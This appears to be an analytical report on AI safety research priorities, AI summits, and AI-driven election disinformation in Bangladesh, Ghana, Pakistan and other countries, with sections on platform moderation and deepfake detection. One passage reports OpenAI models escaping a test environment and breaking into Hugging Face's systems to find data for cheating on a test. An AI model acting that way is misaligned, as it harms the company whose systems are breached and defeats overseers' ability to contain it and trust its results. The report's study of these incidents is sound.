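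Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?*, from November 2026, is the most detailed recent attempt to find out what researchers study. It covers main-track papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these papers, 76.5% came from machine-learning conferences, 21.1% from language-technology conferences, and 2.5% from ethics conferences.

After a language model selected the safety and ethics papers, a second model recorded each paper's methods and evidence and the harms it mentioned. To check the results, Silva and Oduro ran samples through a model from a different company. One of the two researchers judged 131 labels on which the models differed and chose the study's original label in 73% of cases.

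About 94% of the safety papers relied on automated measurements, and 0.4% audited a system. 11% mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. The study found 254 papers that focused on race, and three of them described the racial harm in safety terms.

Some of this follows from the study's narrow definition of safety. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this, so they also recorded each abstract's vocabulary separately from its category. The finding about those three papers does not depend on how Silva and Oduro separated the two fields.

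The race figures cover harm to Black people, which overlaps with geography but is distinct from it. For example, a study of speech software that fails Black Americans is about a rich country, and a study of an Indian lender that discriminates by caste is about the Global South but not about Black people. The figures therefore don't measure how much attention safety researchers pay to Africa, let alone to Asia.

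Publication counts are good evidence of what the leading conferences accept and how that changes over time, but a poor guide to how much effort goes into a problem. In the same count, the study found only 28 safety papers on AI control, scheming, dangerous-capability tests and biological risk combined, and just one was mainly about biological risk, even though these are central concerns of the companies and institutes. Much of their work on these topics appears in company reports, preprints and workshops, which the study did not include. Research on AI harm in Nigeria could be missing for the same reason if it appears in law journals or reports by local charities.

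### From Bletchley to Delhi

Governments have argued over the agenda most openly at the AI summits, and each host has changed the theme. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley in November 2023, called it the AI Safety Summit and concentrated on frontier models. Twenty-eight countries, including Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria, signed the declaration, as did the European Union. The declaration listed cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of particular concern, so the agenda included a risk related to elections from the start.

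At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the hosts added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda alongside safety. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and governments agreed to cooperate on safety science, which led to the network of AI safety institutes. France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to investment, work and AI in the public interest. The United States and Britain declined to sign its final statement.

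The AI Impact Summit, held in Delhi in February 2026, was the first of the series in the Global South. India organised it around people, the planet and progress, with working groups on seven themes. One theme was "safe and trusted AI", and others included skills, science and access to AI resources.

Safety in the narrow sense had therefore gone from the main subject to one of several. This is some evidence against a few countries permanently controlling the agenda, since the host has a good deal of freedom to set it. But much of the space once given to extreme risk went to investment, growth and wider access to AI rather than to present harms. A government that wants more AI and a campaigner who wants audits of welfare software may both complain about the old agenda but want quite different things from a new one.

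Summit declarations are also not binding. The Seoul promises had more practical effect than most because companies turned them into procedures, but this let the companies choose the categories of harm. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) finds a similar pattern in formal rules. The EU's AI Act and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, are gaining influence, although most Global Majority countries had no part in writing them. The newer UN dialogue and scientific panel are partly a response to that problem.

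### The order that withdrew two models

A government with frontier AI companies on its territory can act on its own safety concerns by restricting their models, a power that no summit can give to other governments. In June 2026 Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Shortly afterwards the American government issued an export-control directive, and Anthropic suspended access to both models. Officials were concerned that a possible jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, could unlock abilities useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic disputed their assessment. Domino and Weedon report that the government provided no clear process or standard of evidence, and that it eventually lifted the restrictions.

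People in other countries who had started to rely on the models had no formal part in either decision. A foreign institute, whether in Nairobi or Paris, would have had to stop if it was halfway through testing them. Dependence on American decisions is therefore a problem for wealthy countries too, though they have more money for alternatives and more influence in Washington.

Cyber-offence was already a standard category with its own tests and thresholds, and it concerned American national security. A disputed finding about it was enough to interrupt access to two leading models. A Kenyan regulator worried about election forgeries would have no comparable way to make an American company withdraw a model worldwide.

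The order may still have been justified. If the officials were right about the jailbreak, the suspension may also have protected hospitals and banks in countries with weak cyber defences. But those countries could not examine the evidence or weigh that protection against losing the models.

A few weeks later OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, looking for data that would help them cheat on a test. Domino and Weedon criticise the public discussion for focusing on the models' behaviour. An independent investigation excluded governance, even though it described several human decisions that contributed to the incident. Those are fair criticisms, but the break-in also gives the institutes a good reason to test for dangerous model behaviour.

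### Should the institutes be doing something else?

A defender of the institutes can reply that governments told the institutes to test frontier models and that they have the skills to do it. Fixing a dangerous flaw before release can also protect users in every country at once. Auditing welfare software in Colombia, by contrast, requires the ministry's records, knowledge of Colombian law and the authority to demand answers. A British institute has none of these, and Colombians might reasonably object if it tried to do the audit.

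The institutes are also small. *Open Veins* puts their average budget at $10 million, with a few dozen staff each, though Britain's started with far more money. According to AISI's summary of its published advice, the French institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources start by asking what decision a test will inform, for whom, and which results would change it. By that standard, testing whether a model can help with biological weapons makes sense, because the company can add safeguards or delay the release. A finding about a welfare system is useful only if somebody has the power to correct the system.

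*Open Veins* goes too far in concluding from the institutes' mandates that no institution created in the current wave will close the accountability gap in the South. The institutes in Kenya and Singapore focus more on the deployment risks that critics describe than the usual account suggests. Adan and colleagues report that Kenya's institute has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate to assess AI systems in use in African settings, though they found no public record of dedicated computing power. Singapore's institute has published guidance on testing whole AI systems in realistic conditions instead of models alone.

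The defence is stronger for the institutes than for the governments that wrote their mandates. Ministers chose to create bodies for frontier models, and they could create or fund others for systems in use. Southern governments could do the same for software that their own ministries buy. The defence also does not explain why the leading institutes should run nearly everything in a joint test. Adan and colleagues propose that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. Kenya could then run and score its own fraud tasks, and no one would have to stop testing for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

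## What has AI done to elections in fragile democracies?

AI has filled some recent campaigns in fragile democracies with invented voters, cloned voices and false news. Nobody has shown that it changed who won, but few people have tried to measure its effect on voters outside the United States and Europe. AI can also damage an election in ways that don't appear in the vote count.

Most of the evidence comes from local fact-checkers and from AI companies' reports about customers they have banned. The widest comparison is *Safeguarding Democracy* (2025) by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports elections. The report covers the 2024 votes in Bangladesh, Ghana, Indonesia, Mexico, Mongolia, Pakistan and South Africa. Not all of these countries are fragile democracies. Ghana has long had a reputation as one of Africa's strongest.

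### Five channels

Deepfakes of candidates get the most attention. In Mexico, fake videos portrayed candidates as soft on organised crime. In Indonesia, a video showed the former dictator Suharto, who died in 2008, endorsing the Golkar party. A candidate can deny a video, but voters then need someone they trust to tell them whether the denial is true. Pakistan's information ministry runs a website about false stories, but critics fear that the government will use it against its opponents. Those opponents' supporters have little reason to believe the website's corrections.

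Cloned voices are cheaper to make than fake video and give the audience less to check. In Ghana, some fabricated recordings linked the opposition candidate, John Mahama, to election rigging, and others made Vice-President Mahamudu Bawumia seem to insult Ghanaians. According to International IDEA, radio is still the main source of news across Africa, and two-thirds of people listen at least a few times a week. A forged clip played on the radio reaches people who will never see the correction on a fact-checker's website.

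Convincing forgeries also help politicians dismiss genuine recordings as fake, an effect researchers call the "liar's dividend". This matters more where prosecutors and auditors are weak, because a leaked recording may be the only evidence of corruption the public gets.

Networks of fake accounts are older than generative AI. Before Bangladesh's election in January 2024, the governing Awami League built an online network of 8,000 people. Of about 660 pages, profiles and groups that promoted the party, only 19% named it in their titles. AI can replace some of the people who write the posts, and companies now sell such campaigns. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a campaign of Russian origin, apparently run by a marketing company, that targeted Africa and Britain. In a fragile democracy, the party that benefits from a network may also control the regulator. Bangladesh's government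 at the time used platforms' tools for reporting disinformation to order the removal of "fake" posts.

Sexualised fakes of women politicians do harm even when nobody believes them. Mexico had two cases of synthetic pornography of women candidates in 2024, during a campaign with record political violence. In Pakistan, AI-made content targeted women and transgender politicians. Such fakes can humiliate a woman into leaving politics and deter others from entering, so proving that an image is false undoes little of the damage. Punishing the person who made it would do more, but that requires police and courts willing to act. Mexico's electoral institute keeps a national register of people sanctioned for political violence against women. Election results also don't show the harm, because they don't include women who decided not to stand.

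Cruder tools can serve the same purpose as deepfakes. Van Damme (2025), in *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, found that the sexist attacks on Netumbo Nandi-Ndaitwah, now Namibia's president, used simple edited images rather than deepfakes.

Chatbots can misinform voters without anybody intending it. Indonesian parties offered chatbots that answered questions in the candidates' voices, and some of the answers were wrong or misleading. Mistakes about the polling date or registration rules are worse than mistakes about policy because they could stop someone from voting. A well-funded and trusted electoral body can offer an alternative, as Mexico's did with Inés, a WhatsApp assistant that passed suspicious messages to human fact-checkers. Where the electoral body lacks both money and trust, voters may find it easiest to ask a commercial chatbot. There is little evidence,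 however, that chatbot errors have stopped many people from voting.

A company could also change a chatbot's instructions to promote its own politics. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or sinus treatments. People noticed quickly because it was so clumsy. A subtler attempt would be harder to spot, and the persuasion experiment described below was designed to test that possibility.

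### Bangladesh's invented voters

AI content became routine in Bangladesh within two years. An analysis of the January 2024 campaign found that AI had generated only 1.9% of the misleading content. Protests brought down Sheikh Hasina's Awami League government that summer, and the country voted again on 12 February 2026. By then, fact-checkers were finding about fifty AI videos a day.

The wave of AI campaign videos in Bangladesh began in June 2025 among supporters of Jamaat-e-Islami, an Islamist party. Dismislab, a Bangladeshi fact-checking group, reviewed 70 videos from an eleven-day period, most of them made with Google's video generator Veo. They showed AI-generated rickshaw pullers, fruit sellers and clerics endorsing a party. Together the videos had over 23 million views, according to The Daily Star's *AI dominates pre-election campaigns in Bangladesh*. Supporters of the Bangladesh Nationalist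 Party (BNP), a former ally of Jamaat and now its main rival, soon joined in. A Jamaat official told Dismislab that local media cells and supporters were probably behind the videos and that there was no organised campaign. He said the party planned to use AI more formally later.

Most of these videos showed invented people, such as a fruit seller who supported Jamaat, so they were not deepfakes. They faked public opinion, which is harder to refute than a deepfake of a politician because there is no real person who can deny having said it.

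In the first half of January 2026, Dismislab found around 800 AI videos. Prothom Alo's *Unlabelled AI videos fuel confusion ahead of polls* reported that 60% of those on Facebook were not labelled as AI. Daily Dhaka Times' *Investigation Uncovers AI-Generated Political Endorsements* (2026) reported that one Facebook page, Uttorbongo Television, had posted 35 videos in favour of Jamaat's election symbol. Another clip, in which a man presented as a Hindu promised that "we Hindus" would vote for Jamaat, passed 1.6 million views, according to The Daily Star's *They look like voters. They’re AI*.

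Deepfakes circulated as well. Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh’s 2026 election* (2026) describes images of the BNP leader Tarique Rahman at events he never attended, and videos of his mother, the former prime minister Khaleda Zia, walking around when she was known to be seriously ill. Dismislab found other videos that used the likeness of his daughter Zaima to ask for votes.

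Nobody appears to have measured how all this affected the vote. View counts include repeat views and viewers abroad, so 23 million views doesn't mean that 23 million voters watched. Supporters of the two main parties also attacked each other at about the same rate, so some of the effect may have cancelled out. In one sample of AI content, The Daily Star counted 27 items against the BNP, all from pro-Jamaat pages, and 26 against Jamaat, nearly all from pro-BNP pages. Asia News Network's *Praise and smear around Bangladesh’s February elections spread online* reports another Dismislab investigation, which found that much of the misinformation served less to persuade voters than to show which party had momentum.

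The exclusion of the Awami League distorted the election much more than AI did. The authorities had suspended the party's activities and blocked its registration, so its supporters could not vote for it. Commonwealth observers called the election peaceful and orderly, but the party complains that it was removed from the contest before voters could decide. It has an obvious interest in saying so, and its own government had persecuted and arrested BNP officials before the 2024 vote. Still, its exclusion certainly took a choice away from many voters, and nobody can show that the videos did the same.

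A covert campaign also promoted the excluded party, the Awami League. The Bangladeshi newspaper Manab Zamin (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had found an automated network using Claude to write and spread false news in Bengali. The network targeted rural people and defamed the party's opponents. Anthropic shut it down, closing 29 accounts, according to the newspaper. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, a period that includes the election and the six months after it.

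Targeting people in villages is worrying because they often have fewer ways to check a story. But fewer than half of Bangladeshis were online in 2024, which limits how many people a network like this can reach directly. The case shows that a company can catch a campaign in Bengali, but not how many campaigns it misses or how many people read the articles.

### A fake youth movement in Ghana

Evidence for the best-documented influence operation around Ghana's December 2024 election comes from one company's account of its own customers. OpenAI first reported the operation in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) and gave the details in *Covert influence operation* (2025). It linked the activity to DigitSol, a business with offices in Ghana and the United Arab Emirates. The operators used ChatGPT to write English articles for a website called "Empowering Ghana", which posed as a youth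 initiative but gave a contact address in Australia. The articles praised Bawumia and criticised Mahama.

The operators then faked an audience. They asked ChatGPT for sets of about 30 short comments praising one of Bawumia's policies, and a single account would post all 30. OpenAI estimated that most of the website's Instagram posts with 30 to 32 comments had zero to two real ones. The website's Instagram account showed about 900,000 followers, a number the operators had probably inflated, since 54% of those followers also followed one account about Australian legislation. On X, where the figures look more believable, the website's account had 1,535 followers.

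OpenAI banned the accounts before the vote, which Bawumia lost. The company rated the operation's impact at two on a scale of one to six, which means that the operators were active on several platforms but no evidence showed real people spreading their content widely. OpenAI has an interest in reporting that it stopped an operation early and that little harm resulted, but others can check some of its evidence, such as Instagram's public follower information.

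OpenAI could see this operation because the operators used ChatGPT. It would have had much less evidence if they had downloaded an open model and run it themselves. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures and misuse, also lists a network of 171 automated accounts that supported Bawumia from February 2024 and called Mahama a liar and a drunk. A coalition of fact-checkers in Ghana verified more than 100 cases of manipulated media during the election, so we can't infer from the weak results of "Empowering Ghana" what a better campaign could do in a country without such a coalition.

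### Pakistan, where both sides used AI

Imran Khan, the former prime minister, was in prison when Pakistan voted in February 2024. The day before the vote, AI-made content falsely claimed that candidates from his party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), had stepped down. Deepfake videos also called for a boycott. Fakes like these can work by keeping supporters at home, even if they change no one's opinion, and those released the day before a vote leave almost no time for a correction. Pakistani governments have often blocked platforms or shut down the internet, and doing so during a campaign may keep even a prompt correction from reaching voters.

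Candidates aligned with Khan still won the most seats, but not a majority, and the PTI accused the authorities of rigging the result. Nobody knows how many of the party's supporters stayed home because of the fakes.

The PTI also used AI heavily. It held virtual rallies at which a synthetic version of Khan gave speeches, which were not always labelled as AI-generated. A ban on synthetic candidates would have made it harder for him to reach voters at all. According to International IDEA, language models handled Urdu poorly, which made AI content less credible. This gave Pakistani voters some accidental protection.

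Warnings about AI can themselves be a problem where the state is not neutral. In June 2026, Zambia's police warned the public not to create or share misleading AI content about officials (Whitehead, 2026, *Zambia Police Warn Against AI-Generated Misinformation Targeting Officials Ahead of 2026 Elections*). The warning does not document a case of interference, and a government could use the same concern as an excuse to arrest its critics. International IDEA records complaints that laws against false information threaten free speech in Bangladesh, Ghana, Indonesia, Mongolia and Pakistan.

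Nigeria votes in early 2027. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that an October forum in Abuja that included the electoral commission warned that cloned voices and deepfakes could undermine the election. By late November, allAfrica's *Nigeria’s Upcoming Election Marred by Rising AI Disinformation* (2026) treated the problem as already present.

### The case against alarm

Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, that people have overestimated AI's influence on election results. They looked back at the 2024 elections and found that older sources of influence, such as politicians who lie, mattered far more.

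They argue that AI misinformation can affect an election only if it reaches voters and changes what they think or do. Reaching them is difficult because voters in a campaign already get more messages than they can absorb. Decades of research suggest that changing their views or behaviour is also hard. A review of 40 field experiments on American campaigns found that contacting voters had an average effect of zero on their choice in general elections. Another study exposed 1.7 million persuadable Americans to an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect.

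They also doubt that better forgeries make much difference. People who share false stories mostly want something that supports their side, and an old photograph with a new caption is enough for that. Van Damme, who partly relies on their essay, agrees that the expected "deepfake election" did not happen in 2024. In much of the Global South, crude edits and misleading captions were still more common than deepfakes.

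Other counts show similar results. Government Technology, an American magazine, cites a study by Britain's Alan Turing Institute of more than 100 national elections since 2023. The researchers found AI interference in 19 of them and no clear sign that results differed from what polls had predicted. Comparing results with polls works only where the polls are reliable, so this method would be least likely to detect a changed result in the countries with the fewest reliable polls.

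Lists of incidents have a similar weakness. Surfshark, a company that sells online privacy tools, counted 235 election deepfakes in 46 countries, 37% of them in the United States (Gibson, 2026, *Surge in election-related deepfakes*). It counted incidents reported by news media, so a country whose press is too weak to investigate fakes will look safer than it is.

The reassuring case in Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* is strongest for countries with a healthy press. They limit it to broadly democratic systems and base it partly on people's reliance on a few trusted sources with reputations to protect. But before Bangladesh's 2024 election, genuine news outlets quoted experts who didn't exist, and in Mongolia mainstream outlets repeated fabricated Russian statements. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more effect where little other information circulates, and that a flood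 of it is more worrying where people don't know whom to trust. Both conditions are common in fragile democracies.

The concern that attention to AI distracts from voter disenfranchisement, attacks on journalists and state oppression is stronger in fragile democracies. In Bangladesh and Pakistan, governments jailed opponents, barred candidates or parties, and censored news or blocked platforms. AI may therefore harm voters more in a fragile democracy than in Germany, yet account for a smaller share of the election's problems.

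If Orembo is right, fakes should do more damage where institutions are weaker. Van Damme's comparison of Namibia, Ecuador, Germany and Singapore offers some support, since media freedom, trust in electoral bodies and the strength of civil society seemed to matter more than the technical quality of the fakes. German regulators and fact-checkers limited the damage, while in Ecuador AI content added to an information war already full of bots, corruption and violence. But the four countries differ in so many ways that the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Hungary has the same European Union rules as Germany, yet Fidesz, the governing party, used AI content extensively in the 2026 election. In *Hungary's 2026 Election*, Krekó, Demény and colleagues call this a turning point in campaigning but also stress its limits.

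### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Chatbots might persuade people where adverts fail, because they can answer each person's objections. In most experiments that support this idea, researchers pay people to have one political conversation with a chatbot that tries to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

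In one study, 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used a custom-built chatbot for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

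If the policy had been on a ballot, eight weeks of covert argument would have moved the vote by about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation would have moved it by 21. The 1-point effect is too small to distinguish from zero (margin of error −1.6 to 3.7 points), though a more sensitive scale combining three questions did detect a very small effect.

The covert chatbot rarely had an opening to argue for or against basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40% of users still never saw the subject mentioned. When the chatbot did raise it, it typically wrote about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users whose habits gave it more openings did not change their minds more than others. Users also rated the covert chatbot as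 slightly more biased and were less keen to keep using it.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a political argument. They add that even a small effect could matter in a close election. They measured the 21-point change immediately after the conversation, so some of it may have faded later.

It is unclear how far the result applies to Ghana or Bangladesh. Openings are probably scarce there too, because most people are likely to use chatbots mainly for other things. But each conversation could have a quite different effect. Someone with few independent news sources might trust a chatbot more than a Californian does, or less because it handles their language badly. The topic was also a policy on which few Americans have firm views. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a prominent election,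 but they base this largely on American research too.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the fakes that have appeared in fragile democracies. It tested what happens when a company secretly changes its own chatbot, while Bangladesh's invented voters reached people through Facebook, where users can see a video about a subject without raising it first.

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of work on extreme AI risks, paid for the study. That funding counts against the claim that the field ignores elections. But all the participants were American voters, so the study does little to fill the gap in evidence about elections elsewhere.

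### When ten thousand votes matter

A hypothetical example shows how a small effect could decide a close election. Suppose 5 million people vote and 20% of them, or 1 million, see a fake. If 1% of those people switch from candidate A to candidate B, A loses 10,000 votes and B gains 10,000. The gap between them changes by 20,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points.

The fake makes B the winner if A would otherwise have won by 50.1% to 49.9%, a lead of 10,000 votes, but not if A was ahead by three points. The 1% is a guess, and research on campaign adverts suggests it may be too high for a single video.

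The effect also depends on what the fake makes people do and where they live. Suppose now that the same 5 million voters elect a parliament from 100 seats, with 50,000 voters in each:

| What happens | Voters affected | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of all voters see the fake, and 1% of those switch sides | 10,000 | 0.4 points nationally |
| 20% of all voters see it, and 1% of those stay at home | 10,000 | about 0.2 points nationally |
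| Everyone in ten seats sees it, nobody else does, and 1% switch sides | 5,000 | 2 points in each of the ten seats |

In the last row, half as many people are affected, but the result could change in more seats. A campaign that knows which seats are close can get more from a fake by aiming it at them, and a local radio station or party WhatsApp group could spread it there cheaply. If both sides do this, as they did online in Bangladesh, some of the effects will cancel out.

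Weak institutions also matter most when a result is close. After South Africa's 2024 election, the uMkhonto weSizwe party went to court over false claims of "missing" votes that fact-checkers had easily disproved. A candidate who lost by 10,000 votes could base a similar lawsuit on a fake recording of an election official. A judge can examine the recording and settle the dispute if both sides trust the court. Otherwise, the recording may keep the result in doubt even if it changed no votes.

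## Are elections in poorer countries less well protected?

When a forged recording of an election official starts to spread, somebody has to notice it, confirm that it is fake and get a correction to voters. Social media platforms, fact-checkers, detection software and foreign donors can all help. Poorer countries generally get less of this help, but wealth doesn't fully explain who gets it. Facebook once gave Brazil's and India's elections higher priority than Germany's, and since 2025 the United States has given up some of its own protection.

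### Facebook in Myanmar

The best-known failure to protect people in a poorer country from online incitement involved mass violence rather than an election. In August 2017 Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of ethnic cleansing against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. UN investigators later called Facebook's role "significant". Amnesty International's *The social atrocity* (2022) found that in the months and years before the campaign, Facebook had become an echo chamber of anti-Rohingya content and its algorithms had promoted posts inciting violence. Amnesty argued that Meta, Facebook's owner, knew or should have known this and owes the Rohingya reparations.

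Amnesty claims that Facebook made mass violence substantially more likely, not that it was the only cause. The security forces carried out the violence, and discrimination against the Rohingya was much older than the platform.

A blog post, *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes*, argues that Facebook pursued growth in Myanmar without hiring for local needs and that AI companies are now doing something similar. The comparison is fair on staffing, but Facebook's algorithms chose what millions of people saw, while a chatbot mostly answers one person at a time. AI-made videos usually still need a platform such as Facebook to reach voters, so the platforms' staffing affects how far AI fakes spread.

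### Where Facebook's hours went

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents. Business Insider's *Facebook spent the equivalent of 319 years* (2021), citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Facebook staff and contractors spent more than 3.2 million hours in 2020 finding, labelling and removing false or misleading information. About 87% of that time, or 2.8 million hours, went to content from the United States, leaving 13% for all other countries combined.

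Other accounts describe these percentages differently. The NZ Herald calls them shares of the budget for developing algorithms that detect misinformation, while the National Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Directions* (2021) calls the 13% a share of staff hours. The Journal's totals support the second reading. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A whistleblower's power* (2021), a reprinted Washington Post report, cites another internal summary from 2020 that put the American share of efforts against misinformation at 84%. The remaining 16% covered France and Italy as well as India, so neither split compares rich countries with poor ones.

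About 90% of Facebook's users lived outside the United States. If the hour figures are right, Facebook spent roughly 60 times as many hours per American user as per user elsewhere. The year was unusual because of the American presidential election, and the figures don't include work on hate speech and violence. A Facebook spokeswoman said that the company had made progress and that native speakers were reviewing content in over 70 languages.

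The documents also show how Facebook ranked countries for election protection. Platformer's *The tier list* describes the plan that managers presented at the end of 2019 for the coming year:

| Tier | Countries | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Brazil, India, United States | "War rooms" that monitored the network continuously, with alerts to election officials |
| One | Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Italy | Similar, with less enforcement and fewer alerts outside the election period |
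| Two | 22 others | No war rooms |
| Three | Everywhere else | Review only of material that moderators passed on |

A high rank did not guarantee good protection. Facebook's researchers found that one user in the RSS, an Indian Hindu nationalist organisation, had generated more than 30 million views. They wrote that much of the inflammatory content they were studying went unflagged because the company had no classifiers, or software that detects posts likely to break the rules, for Hindi or Bengali. In 2020, Facebook also had no misinformation classifiers in Myanmar, Pakistan or Ethiopia, although it had put all three in its highest risk category. The attacks on the Rohingya in Myanmar had taken place three years earlier.

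Miranda Sissons, Facebook's director of human rights policy, defended the ranking to Platformer by saying that, under UN principles, companies should prioritise harms by scale, severity and whether the company can remedy them. That is a good argument for having tiers, but it doesn't justify leaving countries in the highest risk category without basic tools, though according to an internal note, building a hate speech classifier and improving enforcement usually took about a year.

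### What AI companies did

Before the 2024 elections, OpenAI and Anthropic set up their chatbots to direct Americans who asked how to vote to reliable voting websites. OpenAI later did the same for the European Parliament elections. Google was more cautious and restricted which election questions its Gemini chatbot would answer, with India among the first countries covered. Refusing to answer prevents the chatbot from giving a wrong polling date in any country, but it is less useful where the electoral commission has no good website, because voters still have to find the date elsewhere.

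The companies have also banned covert campaigns in poorer countries, including Ghana and Bangladesh. Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide this work between countries, because there has been no leak comparable to Haugen's.

*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) summarises a meeting of researchers held days before the November midterms. Research presented there found that American election officials also needed more money and expertise, and better coordination with AI companies. If officials in the companies' home country have trouble working with them, an election commission in Malawi will probably have more.

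### Fact-checking

Meta pays outside organisations to fact-check posts and is then supposed to limit the spread of false ones. In 2021 India had one of Meta's largest fact-checking networks outside the United States, according to SLPI's *India*, a reposted BBC article. Ten organisations checked posts in English and 11 Indian languages, but India officially recognises 22. A senior official at one of the organisations said they had no authority over what Facebook did with a post after they tagged it.

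Facebook also exempted politicians' own statements from fact-checking, citing free expression. Pratik Sinha, co-founder of the Indian fact-checking site Alt News, said that ruling-party politicians produced much of the country's misinformation. The exemption therefore protected some of the people with the most influence over voters. *The WEIRD governance of fact-checking and the politics of content moderation* (Vinhas and Bastos, 2023) studied fact-checkers outside the West and found that Meta's programme prevented them from holding local politicians to account. The fact-checkers also felt they had to check each side about equally often to satisfy partisan users, which can mislead voters if one side lies much more than the other.

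In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Stray and Sneider (2025), in *Meta Dropped Fact-Checking Because of Politics*, argue that the decision was political but also that the programme had never achieved much trust or scale. The programme continued abroad, so Facebook users in India could have a protection that users in Ohio had lost. But fact-checkers abroad still depend on Meta, which has shown that it will drop the programme when US politics changes.

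### Detection tools

A fact-checker who suspects a file is a deepfake may run it through detection software, which estimates the likelihood that AI made or altered it. The software learns from examples of real and fake media, and it works less well on files that differ from those examples. A file may differ because the speaker uses another language, or because a messaging app has compressed the video and destroyed fine detail.

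WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, runs a rapid response force that connects journalists and fact-checkers with forensic experts. Its *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* reports that 36% of the cases the force analysed gave no reliable result, for reasons such as poor media quality or unrepresentative training data. About 28% of the force's cases came from Europe, so the figure is not a failure rate for poorer countries alone. The rate for all suspicious clips may also be lower, because these were cases that somebody found hard enough to send to experts.

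Tech Policy Press' *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* describes two cases in which these problems combined. In Cambodia, a leaked recording seemed to show a former prime minister ordering an assassination. Some detection tools could not analyse it because they did not support Khmer, and background noise and heavy compression made detection harder still. In Ghana, tools gave uncertain results on a video of a political figure, partly because of compression and partly because of his darker skin.

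Detectors have trouble in general with the deepfakes that people encounter online. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested them on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages, that had circulated in 2024. The best open-source detectors, which anyone can download, did far worse than on older academic tests. *Fit for Purpose?* tested detectors on political deepfakes from social media and found that those from universities and governments did relatively poorly, while paid tools did better. Part of the gap is therefore about money, because a newsroom that can't afford the paid tools has to rely on weaker ones.

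A small drop in accuracy can make a detector much less useful. Suppose an electoral commission checks 100 suspicious clips, of which 10 are fake. A detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 10% of the genuine clips will flag 9 fakes and 9 genuine clips. If compression raises the false alarm rate to 30%, it will flag 27 genuine clips along with the 9 fakes, so three out of four warnings will be wrong. A politician caught on a genuine recording could then cite a false warning as proof of forgery.

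Because of this, *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) proposes judging detectors by their effect in practice as well as their accuracy. Its criteria include whether a tool works in real conditions, whether it treats different groups fairly, and whether the people who need it can access it and understand its results. Test data is also improving. In *The Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS Benchmark for Deepfake Detection*, Roca, Postiglione and colleagues combine more than 50,000 files they made themselves with suspicious media that journalists and human rights defenders had encountered. Developers can use the benchmark to find weaknesses, but tools that handle Khmer still need funding.

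### Help for electoral bodies

Electoral commissions in poorer countries often rely on foreign aid for training and technical advice, and local observer groups rely on it too. USAID, the American development agency, was a major source of this aid until the Trump administration froze foreign aid in January 2025. By March the administration had cancelled 83% of the agency's programmes, and USAID closed in July. Much of its election funding had gone through three American organisations, one of which specialised in advising electoral commissions. All three had to lay off or furlough staff.

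Few of these programmes were mainly about AI, but they paid for people who would have to respond to a fake. For example, an observer group that collects results from a sample of polling stations can tell the public whether the official count looks right, even while a forged recording is convincing people that officials rigged it. Without the observers, the forgery is harder to refute. The size of this effect is unknown. Governments had also sometimes used the American money as an excuse to dismiss observers as foreign agents.

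The administration also cut support at home, including federal funding for a centre that warned American election offices about cyberattacks. Those offices can still ask their states for money, a better fallback than most election commissions in aid-dependent countries have.

Other donors and organisations remain. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) has assisted elections in more than 100 countries and territories. UNDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Elections* (2026) describes electoral bodies as facing "more cycles, fewer resources". International IDEA's *Lessons on AI from Francophone and Lusophone Africa to the world #6* reports on a series of AI workshops for electoral officials and others involved in elections. Southern African electoral commissions also discussed AI at their annual conference in Eswatini in December 2025. Workshops like these are useful, but commissions need enough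 staff to act on what they learn.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Electoral Authorities Need an AI Framework* reports that more than half of electoral authorities expect AI to harm the information environment around their next election, and that nearly one in three already use it in some form.

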